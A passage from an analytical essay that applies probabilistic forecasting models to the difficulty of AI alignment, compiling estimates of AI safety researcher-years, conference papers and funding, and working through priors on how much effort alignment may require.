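The concentration follows from the prior. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/γ per researcher-year, the chance that the problem needs more than *N* researcher-years is very nearly γ/(γ + *N*). The required effort therefore has an 80% chance of lying between γ/9 and 9γ, an 81-fold range. A field growing at 11% a year covers that range in 42 years. A more uncertain forecaster can spread their belief over several values of γ, which makes the peak wider and flatter. So this objection, too, is partly about the prior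 that Davidson combined with the absolute count. But it does show that, because exponential growth turns a wide range of effort into a narrow range of dates, a forecaster who counts researcher-years needs to think harder about the plausible range of difficulty.

### Calibrating against a typical field

A forecaster who counts percentage increases must still estimate how likely a 1% increase in cumulative effort is to succeed. Davidson derived this probability from his calendar-year estimate, a 1/300 chance of success in the first year of AI research. He based that estimate on the record of other scientific and technical efforts, whose workforces were also growing, so it already accounts for ordinary growth. Only unusually fast or slow growth should change the forecast.

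For ordinary growth he used 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014. He set the chance per 1% increase so that the proportional and calendar counts would give identical forecasts if AI research had grown at this rate. Then he substituted AI's actual growth, for which his preferred figure was 11% a year, based on the increase in peer-reviewed AI papers over the previous two decades.

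A year of 4.3% growth contains 4.2 increases of 1%, and a year of 11% growth contains 10.5. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 become 159 typical years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 become 40. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to 299 earlier failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

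- 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2% under the calendar count
- 40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0% under the proportional count.

The second figure assumes 2.5 times as many trials per year as the first, but it is only about twice as large because past failures also count for more. However fast the field grows, this method can't give a chance above 16/80, or 20%, which is the answer from the time-invariant rule.

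These estimates date from 2021 and now mainly illustrate the method. The result depends heavily on the two growth rates. Individual research fields vary widely, and small ones may grow faster than research as a whole. If the typical rate is 8.6%, at the high end for individual fields, the chance by 2036 is 5.1% instead of 8%. Davidson's sources for AI's own growth ranged from 3% a year, for publications over the latest decade, to 21%, for attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. With a typical rate of 4.3%, the chance is 3.2% at the low end of that range and 11% at the high end. The first-trial probability matters even more. Changing the calendar value from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the result under the proportional count from 3.3% to 13%.

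The proportional count is also more sensitive to how quickly the forecaster learns from failure, because it includes more failures. If the forecaster assumes half a virtual success instead of one, the calendar estimate falls from 4.2% to 3.6%, while the proportional estimate falls from 7.9% to 5.8%.

Suppose a field's workforce grew at 11% a year until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. Davidson points out that cumulative effort doesn't immediately grow at 16%, because this year's staff is still small relative to all past work. Over the next 16 years the field gets about 207 trials, compared with 239 if it had always grown at 16%. It has also had fewer failures, which raises the forecast, so the net effect on the chance of AGI by 2036 is small. If a field's growth rate has changed, a forecaster should still calculate trials from cumulative effort, not from the workforce's growth rate.

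Forecasters can also count the same growth twice when calibrating. If someone chose 1/300 for AI because they expected the field to expand quickly, raising the forecast for that growth again would be a mistake. Similarly, for alignment, a first-trial probability based on other young, fast-growing fields needs less adjustment than one based on science as a whole.

### Combining the counts and learning from failure

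A forecaster who is unsure which count is right can weight each one and average the results. Davidson first gave equal weight to the calendar count, the proportional count, and a count in which one trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. The average chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%.

As failures accumulate, a count under which success was likely by now should lose weight to one under which failure was likely. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the failures so far under its count, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. For example, if the probability of no solution by today was 25% under one count and 50% under the other, equal starting weights become one-third and two-thirds.

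This step is necessary, as Davidson illustrates with a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or can never make one. Someone who gives each possibility a weight of one-half must think there is at least a 50% chance that the button stays silent forever. But if they never change the weights, they will assign a 25% chance of a sound to every press, which implies only a 42% chance of silence through the first three presses and contradicts their first estimate. To avoid this, they have to give the silent button more weight after each silent press.

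For AGI the correction was small. The calendar count had given an 82% chance (299/363) of no AGI by 2020, and the proportional count had given 65% (299/458). If each starts with half the weight, the proportional count's weight drops to 44%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 6.1% to 5.9%. If AI research grew at 21% a year instead of 11%, that weight would drop to 38%, because faster growth implies more failed opportunities to develop AGI by 2020.

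The invented field shows how this would work with all three main counts. Suppose the absolute count has a γ of 8,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example, while the calendar and proportional counts use Davidson's 1/300 and his calibration. The probability of 20 years of failure is then 91% under the absolute count, 94% under the calendar count and 78% under the proportional count. Equal starting weights therefore become 35%, 36% and 30%, respectively. Two decades of failure provide very little evidence about which count is right, so the forecast still depends on the weights the forecaster chose at the start.

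Further failure would be more informative if the field kept growing. The absolute count's weight would fall to 14% after another 20 years without a solution, and to below 1% after 40. This also answers the objection about a million years of failure, because the absolute count's influence disappears in a mixture, even though on its own it never gives a less hopeful forecast under exponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that giving the absolute count some weight alongside other counts would produce reasonable behaviour.

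To forecast several years ahead, a forecaster should take the chance under each count that the problem will still be unsolved at the later date, then average those chances using today's weights. This gives the same result as updating the weights every year. Averaging the yearly hazard rates with fixed weights would repeat the mistake with the button.

Even a correctly calculated weighted average depends on the assumption that one of the listed counts is close to right, although there may be others that nobody has thought of. It also reduces a disagreement to a single number. If the absolute count gives a median wait of 4 years and the proportional count gives 20, someone planning a research programme needs both figures, because a plan that works well for one may fail badly for the other.

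## How much alignment research has been done: people, papers and dollars

To apply either effort count to alignment, a forecaster needs to know how much work the field has done so far, how much it does each year, and how fast that yearly amount is growing. Nobody keeps such records, so the available figures are estimates from organisations' websites, conference proceedings and grant databases. Most of these estimates cover all of AI safety, which includes alignment but also testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them against misuse and, in some counts, policy work.

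### People

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and 45 that do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese found them using Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. He estimates that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025. The curve he fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year.

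The figures for individual teams are informed guesses. The list has 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. One version of the list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, though correcting this changes the total by less than 2%.

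The list also covers only organisations that McAleese could identify as working on safety. An academic who does technical safety research objected that many people do such research outside these organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and university programmes in "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organisations. The list also overcounts in places. It gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical FTEs, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

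Some people on the technical list don't work on alignment in a strict sense. About a fifth of the FTEs are at organisations that McAleese classes under evaluations, AI security or forecasting. Another fifth work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A forecaster could reasonably leave the first group out of the count, and a few people would leave out the second.

For an effort count, the most important weakness of McAleese's method is that it assumes each organisation always had its present staff. He knows roughly how many people each one has now and when it was founded, but not how many it had in between. The method therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 and Anthropic 40 in 2021, the years they were founded. For 2015 it gives a total of about 56 technical FTEs. Someone who was in the field then remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese accepted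 that his figure was too high.

He suggested a more realistic model, in which each organisation starts with one person and grows in a straight line to its present size. Applied to his 2025 list, this gives about 25 technical FTEs in 2015, close to what the reader remembered. The two assumptions lead to quite different histories:

- With constant staffing, the listed organisations had done about 3,500 researcher-years of technical work by the end of 2025, and their combined staff had grown by 27% a year since 2015.
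- With gradual hiring, they had done about 2,000 researcher-years, and their staff had grown by 37% a year.

The current workforce is the same in both cases, but assuming constant staff overstates how many people worked in the early years. This makes past work look larger and growth look slower.

Assuming that teams hired gradually is probably closer to the truth, but it misses teams that grew and then shrank. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 20 people in 2023, more than the 15 that the 2025 list gives for the whole company. The list also includes only three organisations that have closed. Others may have closed without leaving a website to find, and their work would be missing from the estimates for the early years.

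Other people's estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers are lower, at about 30 in 2017 and 50 in 2020, compared with 43 and 80 assuming gradual hiring and 110 and 154 assuming constant staffing. But counts of a young field are usually incomplete. McAleese counted about 300 technical FTEs in 2022, and his 2025 list implies about 400 for the same year, assuming constant staffing. One reader noticed that his revisions of past years always went up and inferred that the present figure could be too low by 50% to 100%. As McAleese replied, part of the upward revision for 2022 came from the change in staffing assumption, which weakens the inference.

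Comparing his two headcounts avoids having to reconstruct the past. The count rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% a year, although some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Overall, the evidence supports growth of 20% to 40% a year in technical staff at dedicated organisations.

The number of non-technical staff grew by about 30% a year on average between 2010 and 2025. Whether to include them in a measure of research effort depends on what counts as a solution. Policy researchers are unlikely to find a method for aligning a superintelligent system, but they could help achieve success as Carlsmith defines it, which requires avoiding a loss of control.

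### A wider count of researcher-years

The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives a more inclusive estimate of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of about 10,000. The count starts in 2001, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, and covers universities, companies, government institutes, safety organisations and independent researchers. It includes anyone who spends more than a quarter of their working time on safety, in proportion to the time they spend.

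These numbers come from versions of Claude and ChatGPT, which were asked to start from McAleese's data and correct for the people it leaves out. Without further research, ChatGPT estimated 3,500 to 7,900 person-years and Claude estimated 3,800 to 12,600. Each model then searched for other sources twice. Claude's estimates were 4,500 to 12,000 and 5,300 to 8,700, while ChatGPT's were 9,000 to 23,000 and 12,000 to 26,000. The models disagreed mainly about how much to multiply McAleese's figures by, and the essay couldn't explain the difference.

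The final range runs from the lowest of these figures to the highest, plus 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how neural networks learn. The central figure of 10,000 is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product). It is therefore a midpoint between guesses, and a single unusual answer from ChatGPT would have moved it. If the top of the range had been Claude's highest answer instead, the midpoint would have been about 7,000.

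Claude also estimated 5,000 to 7,500 person-years for the work that meets McAleese's stricter criteria, which can be checked against his lists. Adding up both lists with constant staffing gives about 6,400, which is within that range, but this total includes non-technical organisations and overstates staffing in the early years. Assuming gradual hiring reduces it to about 3,500, and also leaving out non-technical work reduces it to 2,000. For technical alignment research alone, 10,000 person-years is therefore a generous figure unless university and company researchers outside the list did several times as much work as those on it.

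The essay assumes the field grows about 20% a year. If that rate has been steady, a total of 10,000 person-years implies that people now do about 1,800 person-years of work a year. The same calculation gives about 660 at the bottom of the range and 4,900 at the top.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable census for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. If McAleese's technical total has kept growing by 21% to 26% a year, it is now around 750.

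Training programmes could change that number a lot. Fellowships that pair newcomers with experienced mentors expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each fellow spent three months on research, they would add 500 to 625 researcher-years, nearly as many as all the organisations on the technical list did in 2025. McAleese's list counts MATS, one of these programmes, as 20 FTEs, although it accepted about 60 participants for the summer of 2023 alone. Most fellows are beginners, so a forecaster who counts them in full assumes that a beginner's year is worth as much as an expert's.

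### Papers

Past safety papers are easier to count than past safety researchers. Conferences publish their proceedings, and a language model can now classify every paper as safety-related or not from its title and abstract.

One such classification labels 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. They accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count of 999 covers only ICLR and ICML.

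*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found the same pattern at ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. The paper studies how safety research treats racial harm, which required counting safety papers. A language model first selected every paper that might be about safety, then checked those papers' abstracts again and discarded the ones that treated safety as a side issue. This reduced 69,290 papers to 3,172 and then to 2,182. Of those 2,182 papers, 34 were from 2020, 160 from 2023, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025.

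The second stage involves judgement. Another company's model repeated it on a sample of safety and ethics papers and agreed with the original model on whether to keep a paper 85% of the time. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements. Errors of this size affect the exact totals but can't explain a 38-fold increase in five years.

Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences rose 83-fold, roughly doubling every year. Staff at safety organisations have grown by 20% to 40% a year. McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce rose about fivefold assuming constant staffing, or ninefold assuming gradual hiring. The ratio of conference papers to technical FTEs rose from one for every 7 to 15 FTEs in 2019 to more than one per FTE by 2025.

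If a forecaster counts each paper at those three conferences as one trial, 56% of all trials through the end of 2025 took place in 2025. Counting each researcher-year as one trial instead gives a share between 17% and 32%.

The number of safety papers grew partly because the conferences expanded, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. If safety had kept its 2019 share, that expansion alone would have raised the number of safety papers from 9 to about 41. The rest of the increase came from safety's share of accepted papers rising from 0.3% to 6.1%.

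Publishing habits changed too. Early alignment researchers often wrote blog posts and technical reports instead of conference papers. In 2022 the field produced more than 400 Alignment Forum posts and preprints, but the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers. When a researcher switches from forum posts to conference papers, the paper count goes up even if the amount of research stays the same.

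The largest change is in who writes the papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one. Papers with such a link increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The method of finding links misses roughly a tenth of them, which is far too few to change the conclusion.

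Most of the people behind the recent growth are thus missing from McAleese's list. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) supports this reading. It found that nearly all of the long-run growth in computer science papers came from growth in the number of active authors. Output per author has risen only modestly since 2022, when writing with language models began to spread. If the same holds for safety, the number of papers grew mainly because many more people began writing them.

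If the 1,282 papers in Silva's count for 2025 had five authors each, and each author appeared on two of them, about 3,200 people would have written them. Many would have spent only a small part of the year on safety, so the field can have thousands of researchers but only several hundred FTEs at dedicated organisations. This estimate doesn't settle whether work by people outside those organisations should count in full.

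But more authors can't be the whole explanation, because the number of papers linked to safety organisations also grew faster than those organisations' staff. A 2025 paper therefore represents a different amount of work from a 2019 paper, probably less if each year's papers are used to measure all the field's work that year. Paper counts are useful evidence that interest has spread, but they are a poor way to add up research over time.

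### What counts as a safety paper

Paper counts depend on the definition of safety even more than headcounts do. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and classifies general work on robustness and explanation separately. Even so, 35% of the papers that meet this definition are about interpretability and 19% are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

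About a quarter of the papers, 567 in six years, are mainly about alignment itself, if that means training models to behave as intended, supervising systems more capable than their overseers, developing theories of agency, and studying or controlling deceptive models. Including interpretability raises the count to 1,328. Only two papers are mainly about control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. Much control research appears outside conferences, which is another reason to doubt that conference papers represent the field.

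The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project based at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety research: work that aims to make AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness to corrupted data, explainability, bias, and testing of deployed systems, as well as alignment with human intentions. It usually excludes research agendas, and policy research is less likely to qualify. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles and trained a classifier to apply their judgements to a database of English-language research.

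ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year. If growth was steady, researchers published about 14,000 articles in 2023, but the actual figure may be higher because ETO describes an especially large jump that year. For the same year, Silva counted 160 papers at ten conferences.

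A later version of ETO's data, covering 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Over the period, the number of articles with American authors grew by 66%, compared with 365% for Chinese authors and 1,481% for Indian authors. By this count, much of the recent growth in effort came from countries that barely appear in McAleese's list. But a large part of that research concerns the reliability of ordinary AI applications, such as image classifiers, and few people would expect it to solve alignment.

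*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides each paper among the institutions that contributed to it. Out of about 4,400 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it attributes 438 safety and reliability papers to academic institutions and 255 to companies. This prevents large collaborations from being counted several times, but it doesn't measure how much work went into each paper, so a mathematical note counts as much as a year-long experiment by ten people.

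The choice of definition changes both the amount of past work and its growth rate, so a forecaster has to make that choice before calculating anything. Articles under ETO's broader definition grew by 33% a year, while papers under the narrow definitions doubled. The older subjects in ETO's data, such as robustness and explainability, were already large in 2018, so they had less room to grow quickly.

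### Dollars

Money is a useful measure of research effort because it combines staff, computing and everything else in one unit. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025, focuses on funding to reduce risks from advanced AI and excludes work on fairness, privacy and other near-term harms.

The overview cites estimates of global AI safety spending of about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. For 2024, McAleese added up the main funders' grants and reached $111 million. By these estimates, funding grew by 43% a year from 2017 to 2024, or 23% a year from 2019. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of the 2024 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million, and the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI each gave about $10 million.

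No single source gives the cumulative funding total, but two rough methods give similar estimates. McAleese finds that annual funding rose by about $13 million a year on average. Starting from $9 million in 2017, that adds up to about $440 million by the end of 2024. His totals for the largest funders add up to about $430 million, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy. Several large individual donations, including $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, bring the sum close to $500 million.

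Funding has since increased sharply. Estimates gathered by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from public grants, announcements and funders' plans total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, expects to go from $60 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025, is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

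If these plans hold, funders will give more in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the bulletin includes more kinds of funding than McAleese does. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some of the expected 2026 figures are also crude. The one for Longview is simply double the money moved in the first half of the year.

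Grants came to about $100,000 per FTE in 2024 and about $500,000 in 2025, based on McAleese's count of roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs. Salaries can't have risen fivefold in a year, so some of the increase must reflect broader definitions, grants for future years, and spending on things other than the people he counted.

Grant data also show when funders promise money, not when researchers use it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years. That year, the Future of Life Institute also received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese rightly excludes that donation from his yearly figures, since it was larger than all the other funding in his overview and would have made 2021 look like the most productive year in the field's history. Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money twice, because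 some funders give to others. In 2022, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

### The money that grant totals leave out

AI companies pay for much of their safety research themselves and rarely publish what it costs. McAleese estimated their contribution by multiplying the size of each safety team by its typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other expenses. The estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture was a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

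He made that estimate when he thought Anthropic had between 10 and 40 safety staff. Combining his costs per employee with the team sizes in his 2025 list raises the total to about $48 million. Both figures are probably too low, as he acknowledges, because companies that train the largest models can spend far more on computing than the doubling allows. The figures also depend on how each company separates safety research from ordinary product development. For example, some definitions of alignment work include training a chatbot to follow instructions, which companies have to do anyway to sell the product.

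Government spending is another gap in the grant totals. Britain announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, but didn't say how much it would spend each year. McAleese's list includes about 135 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headcount includes these people, but the grant totals leave out most of the money that pays them.

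University spending is even harder to estimate. McAleese's estimates for academic research that the main charitable funders don't pay for range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much related work he includes. He uses a conservative $1 million, plus $10 million from the National Science Foundation in 2023. A reader who thinks general research on robustness and transparency helps solve alignment would prefer a figure near the top of the range.

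### What a dollar buys

Even a complete record of spending wouldn't measure research directly, because the price of research changes. General inflation is the easiest part of this change to correct for. US consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so the $9 million that funders spent in 2017 equals about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars. Adjusting for inflation lowers the growth rate of spending over those seven years from 43% to 38% a year.

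Differences in pay are a bigger problem. McAleese put the cost of a safety researcher, including overheads, at about $300,000 a year at Conjecture and $600,000 at Anthropic and OpenAI. A million dollars would pay for 3.3 researcher-years at Conjecture but only 1.7 at Anthropic or OpenAI. As more of the field's work moves to the best-paying companies, spending can double without adding any researchers. Correcting for this would require a record of what alignment researchers earned each year, and nobody has published one.

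Total expenses were 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mainly mathematical work, and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. Computing is probably part of the reason for the difference. The field has moved from theory towards experiments, so a researcher-year now costs more than it did, even where salaries are similar.

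Whether to remove computing costs depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. If a trial is a year of someone's thinking, a more expensive experiment is still part of the same trial. If a trial is an experiment, spending on computing buys more trials, which a headcount would leave out. But spending is difficult to use as a measure in practice, because the same budget buys far more computation now than it did ten years ago.

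### The totals compared

Technical researcher-years are the most usable of the three units. A researcher-year at least involves the same amount of human time in 2025 as in 2015, whereas the work behind a paper and the price of research have both changed a great deal. The main weakness is that researcher counts leave some people out. This would not affect the effort-weighted age if the missing share were constant, but the paper counts suggest that it has grown. If outside researchers' work counts, effort has grown faster than McAleese's list implies, which would shorten the forecast under the absolute count.

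Each yearly flow in the table covers the last full year of data unless the row gives another date. Growth rates are averages over the period each count covers, or since the year shown.

| What is counted | Cumulative total | Yearly flow | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher-years at organisations listed by McAleese, constant staffing | 3,500 by end of 2025 | about 600 | 27% since 2015 |
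| The same organisations, gradual hiring | 2,000 by end of 2025 | about 600 | 37% since 2015 |
| All safety person-years, from *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* | about 10,000 by early 2026 (range 3,600 to 27,000) | about 1,800, if growth was steady | 20% |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1,329 from 2019 to 2025 | 744 (999 in 2026 without NeurIPS) | 109% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences, from Silva | 2,182 from 2020 to 2025 | 1,282 | 107% |
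| Safety articles in the broad sense, from ETO | 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 | about 14,000, if growth was steady | 33% |
| Grants counted by McAleese | about $0.5 billion by end of 2024 | $111 million | 43% since 2017, 23% since 2019 |
| Those grants plus the broader 2025 total from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | about $1 billion by end of 2025 | $550 million ($1.8 billion expected in 2026) | more than threefold expected in 2026 |

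## What the effort so far implies about the difficulty of alignment

If the central estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is right, about 10,000 person-years of work have not solved alignment, so solving it will take more than that. How much more a forecaster should expect it to take depends largely on how hard they thought the problem was before the work began.

### The difficulty threshold

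Owen Cotton-Barratt offers a simple model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project on how to choose between research problems. In the model, every problem has a difficulty threshold, *D*, and people solve it when their cumulative effort reaches *D*. Nobody knows *D* in advance, but if *N* researcher-years have produced no solution, a forecaster rules out every value of *D* up to *N* and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

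The model is meant for problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that *D* should have no more than a 30% chance of falling in any given tenfold range. A convenient prior is uniform on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. Under this prior, *D* is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000, and the chance that it lies below *N* is ln(*N*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*). To pass the 30% test, *y* must be at least 2,150 times *x*.

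After *N* researcher-years of failure, the chance of success by the time the total reaches *N*′ is the probability that *D* lies between *N* and *N*′, divided by the probability that it lies above *N*:

[ln(*N*′/*x*) − ln(*N*/*x*)] ÷ [ln(*y*/*x*) − ln(*N*/*x*)] = ln(*N*′/*N*)/ln(*y*/*N*).

The lower limit no longer matters, because failure so far has ruled out that end of the range. The upper limit is still needed because every doubling of effort gets an equal share of the probability. Without a limit, there would be infinitely many doublings, so each share would be zero. Sevilla and Erdil's prior over rates needed a similar fix.

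With 10,000 person-years already spent, the choice of limit has these effects:

| Upper limit on *D* (person-years) | Chance that the next 10,000 person-years succeed | Median total effort required |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30% | 32,000 |
| 1 million | 15% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 10% | 316,000 |
| 1 billion | 6% | 3.2 million |

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt finds it reassuring that the estimated chance of success depends on the logarithm of the assumed limit on difficulty. Raising the limit from 10 million to 1 billion lowers the chance of success in the next doubling only from 10% to 6%, so a bad guess about the limit matters little when comparing research problems. It matters far more when estimating how hard alignment is, because the same change multiplies the median difficulty by ten.

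The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt recommended estimating the present chance that it does and multiplying the model's probability of success by that chance. The model can also be used to update an earlier estimate of that chance. If *D* lies between 100 and 10 million, a solvable problem had a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 10,000 person-years of work, while an impossible one was certain to remain unsolved. A forecaster who began with a 20% chance that alignment is impossible should now raise it to 29%.

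Ruling out every *D* below *N* also assumes that people would have noticed if alignment had been solved, which they might not have. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) includes an optimistic scenario in which existing techniques, such as training models on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. If half of such early successes would go unnoticed, the same prior leaves a 25% chance that the necessary methods already exist. Someone who counts alignment as solved only when people can recognise the solution would include the work of confirming it in *D*, and could still rule out every value below *N*.

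### A fixed threshold or a run of bad luck

In the earlier forecasts, every researcher-year had the same unknown chance of success, so luck affected how long a solution took. If that chance were one in 5,000, the field would still have had a 14% chance of going 10,000 researcher-years without a solution. If the problem instead required a fixed 5,000 researcher-years, it would have been solved halfway through. The lack of a solution therefore rules out an easy problem if the threshold is fixed, but only makes one improbable under the earlier forecasts. Cotton-Barratt accepts that luck and uneven resources make a fixed threshold a simplification, but doubts that they change the forecast much.

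The shape of the prior matters more for forecasting. The next researcher-year succeeds with probability 1/*N* under the time-invariant rule and 1/(*N* ln(*y*/*N*)) under the log-uniform prior. The two agree only when *y* is about 2.7 times *N*, so someone who applies the time-invariant rule to alignment today is as hopeful about the coming year as someone who uses the log-uniform prior and is certain that the problem needs no more than 27,000 person-years in total.

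The log-uniform prior looks more like the proportional count, since each 1% increase in cumulative effort starts with an equal chance of success. But under this prior each failure raises the chance that the next increase succeeds, whereas under Davidson's rule each failure lowers it. There are 1,157 increases of 1% between 100 and 10 million person-years, and under the prior the threshold lies in exactly one of them. By 10,000 person-years, 463 have failed, and the chance that the next one succeeds has risen from 1 in 1,157 to 1 in 694. At 9.9 million person-years, the forecaster would be almost certain of success within the next 1%, but should by then doubt the 10 million limit instead.

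### What two decades of failure rule out

If the alignment field has grown by 20% a year and done 10,000 person-years of work in total, it had done only about 260 by 2006 and 1,600 by 2016. The total equals about five and a half years of work at the present pace, so a problem that would take today's workforce six years from scratch would still be unsolved. Twenty-five years without a solution therefore rules out only the easy versions of alignment and isn't strong evidence that the problem is very hard.

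How much a forecaster should learn from this depends on their prior. Suppose one forecaster's prior has a median of 1,000 person-years and another's has a median of 100,000. The table shows how each should update after 10,000 person-years of failure, first with log-uniform priors that extend a hundredfold either side of the median, then with the constant-chance prior with one virtual success.

| Prior median | Form of prior | Chance of failure up to now | New median total | Chance that the next 10,000 person-years succeed |
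|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Log-uniform, 10 to 100,000 | 25% | 32,000 | 30% |
| 1,000 | Constant unknown chance | 9% | 21,000 | 48% |
| 100,000 | Log-uniform, 1,000 to 10 million | 75% | 316,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | Constant unknown chance | 91% | 120,000 | 8% |

A forecaster who expected alignment to take 1,000 person-years has been surprised to find it still unsolved, and must raise their median by a factor of 21 under the constant-chance prior or 32 under the log-uniform prior. A forecaster who expected 100,000 already thought failure at this stage was likely, so their median changes less. It rises by a fifth under the constant-chance prior and triples under the log-uniform prior, which had put a quarter of its weight below 10,000 person-years.

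Someone who found the two starting points equally plausible should now favour the harder one by 3 to 1 or 10 to 1, depending on the form of the prior. If only the roughly 2,000 technical researcher-years at dedicated organisations count, those odds fall to between 2 and 3 to 1. Past effort can barely distinguish between the higher difficulties, so a forecaster needs other evidence to do that. It shifts the odds towards a prior with a median of 10 million person-years over one with a median of 100,000 by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, because both already implied that alignment would probably still be unsolved.

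### Chris Olah's scale

Comparing alignment with other large undertakings gives some evidence of its difficulty. In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a diagram of how different groups spread their beliefs about how hard alignment is. Its horizontal axis is labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

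The difficulty axis has no units, and people disagree about what it measures. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* treats it as an informal ranking and replaces it with a scale of techniques, from "alignment by default" at level 1 to impossibility at level 10. The difficulty is the level of the least advanced technique that would be enough. A higher level doesn't necessarily take more effort, since a more powerful technique may turn out to be easier to develop. *Understanding how hard alignment is* measures difficulty as the number of calendar years humanity would take to build aligned AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident that the AGI would be aligned.

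*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* expresses the scale in person-years, so the other projects can be compared at the point where they had received as much work as alignment has. Its author, who gives only the name Roger, asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 for the historical totals. The estimate for alignment ranges from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, so the comparison uses both ends and the midpoint.

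| Project | Total person-years | At 3,600 | At 10,000 | At 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | About 1870: safety valves in use, two laws of thermodynamics known | 1880–1890: close to done | 1895 or later: nearly or fully done |
| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | About 1945: V-2 missiles hitting London | About 1950: captured V-2s test-fired in the US | About 1954: a Moon landing still seemed decades or generations away |
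| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far | Roughly the present: three lines of attack ruled out | Not reached | Not reached |

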